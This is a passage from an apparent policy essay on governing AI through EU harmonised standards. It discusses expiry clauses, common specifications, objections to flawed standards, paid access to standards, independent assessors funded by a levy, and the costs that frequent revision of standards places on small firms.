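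Expiry dates are safer for the privileges a regime grants, such as grandfathering, safe harbours and preemption, than for the duties it imposes. If a whole safety regime had an expiry date, companies that wanted no rules could block its renewal. When the shipping exemption ended, by contrast, ordinary competition law applied and ships kept sailing. Laws can also lapse without much support for ending them. An American law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed in autumn 2025 during a budget dispute, although few members of Congress wanted it to end, and Congress took six weeks to restore it.

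### Ways to replace or restrict a standard

If the standards bodies fail to deliver standards, the Commission can write common specifications, but it must repeal them once it cites a standard that covers the same requirements. Common specifications are EU legislation, so anyone can read them for free.

Officials can write precise specifications and keep them current, as the European Commission did for HIV and hepatitis tests. It issued them in 2002, amended them several times and replaced them in 2022. Makers of HIV antibody tests had to try each test on at least 400 positive samples of the most common type of the virus and on 5,000 blood donors. No more than 0.5% of the donors could get a false positive, and a second laboratory could repeat the check.

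Blood tests have a right answer, but experts still disagree about how to measure whether a CV ranker is fair. Officials would also need technical staff, and large companies could lobby those officials directly. When the AI standards ran late, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules instead of writing its own specifications, so the legal power to write specifications may have little effect without staff to use it.

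A government or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard, which is quicker than writing a new one. In 2015 the Commission restricted a standard for earth-moving machinery because its rules on what drivers can see from the cab were inadequate. Manufacturers could still use the rest of the standard, but had to show by other means that drivers could see people nearby.

Outsiders can spot such faults only if they can read the standard. The standards bodies worry that free access would destroy the sales income that pays for their work. American evidence eases that worry slightly. The non-profit Public.Resource.Org spent fifteen years publishing online standards that form part of American law, and a federal appeals court noted in 2023 that one of the publishers suing it, ASTM, had increased its sales over that period. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, already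 gives its standards away and relies largely on membership fees. That arrangement makes a standards body more dependent on its members, many of which are large companies, unless public money replaces the lost sales.

### Assessors whom clients do not pay

In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly once researchers chose them at random and paid them from a central fund. Illinois will require auditors for frontier developers, and Bullock expects that, without such changes, these auditors will compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

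A reform that works can still fail politically. Credit rating agencies, paid by the banks whose bonds they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage bonds that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would choose which agency rated each bond. The final law replaced the board with a study, which the securities regulator delivered in 2012. Banks still choose their own agencies.

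Paying assessors from a levy on sales would also help entrants. Under a 0.1% levy, a firm with €3 million in revenue would pay €3,000 and a firm with €100 million would pay €100,000, instead of each paying €23,900 for a ten-day review. Large firms would therefore have a reason to oppose the levy.

### What firms pay for flexibility

Firms can't rely on a rule that governments can change at any time. Suppose a firm spends €150,000 on meeting a standard. That comes to €15,000 a year if the standard lasts ten years and €50,000 a year if it lasts three. Fixed costs like this are hardest on small firms, so frequent revision can keep out the same entrants that suffer when incumbents block change. It also gives auditors and consultants more work.

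Advance notice reduces this cost. When a new version of a harmonised standard replaces an old one, a notice in the Official Journal can keep the old version's presumption of conformity in force until a stated date. With two years' notice, Shortlist's maker could add a new bias test to its next planned release instead of paying for an emergency release. Job applicants would wait up to two years for the better test, so an authority that found a serious fault in the meantime would have to use Article 82.
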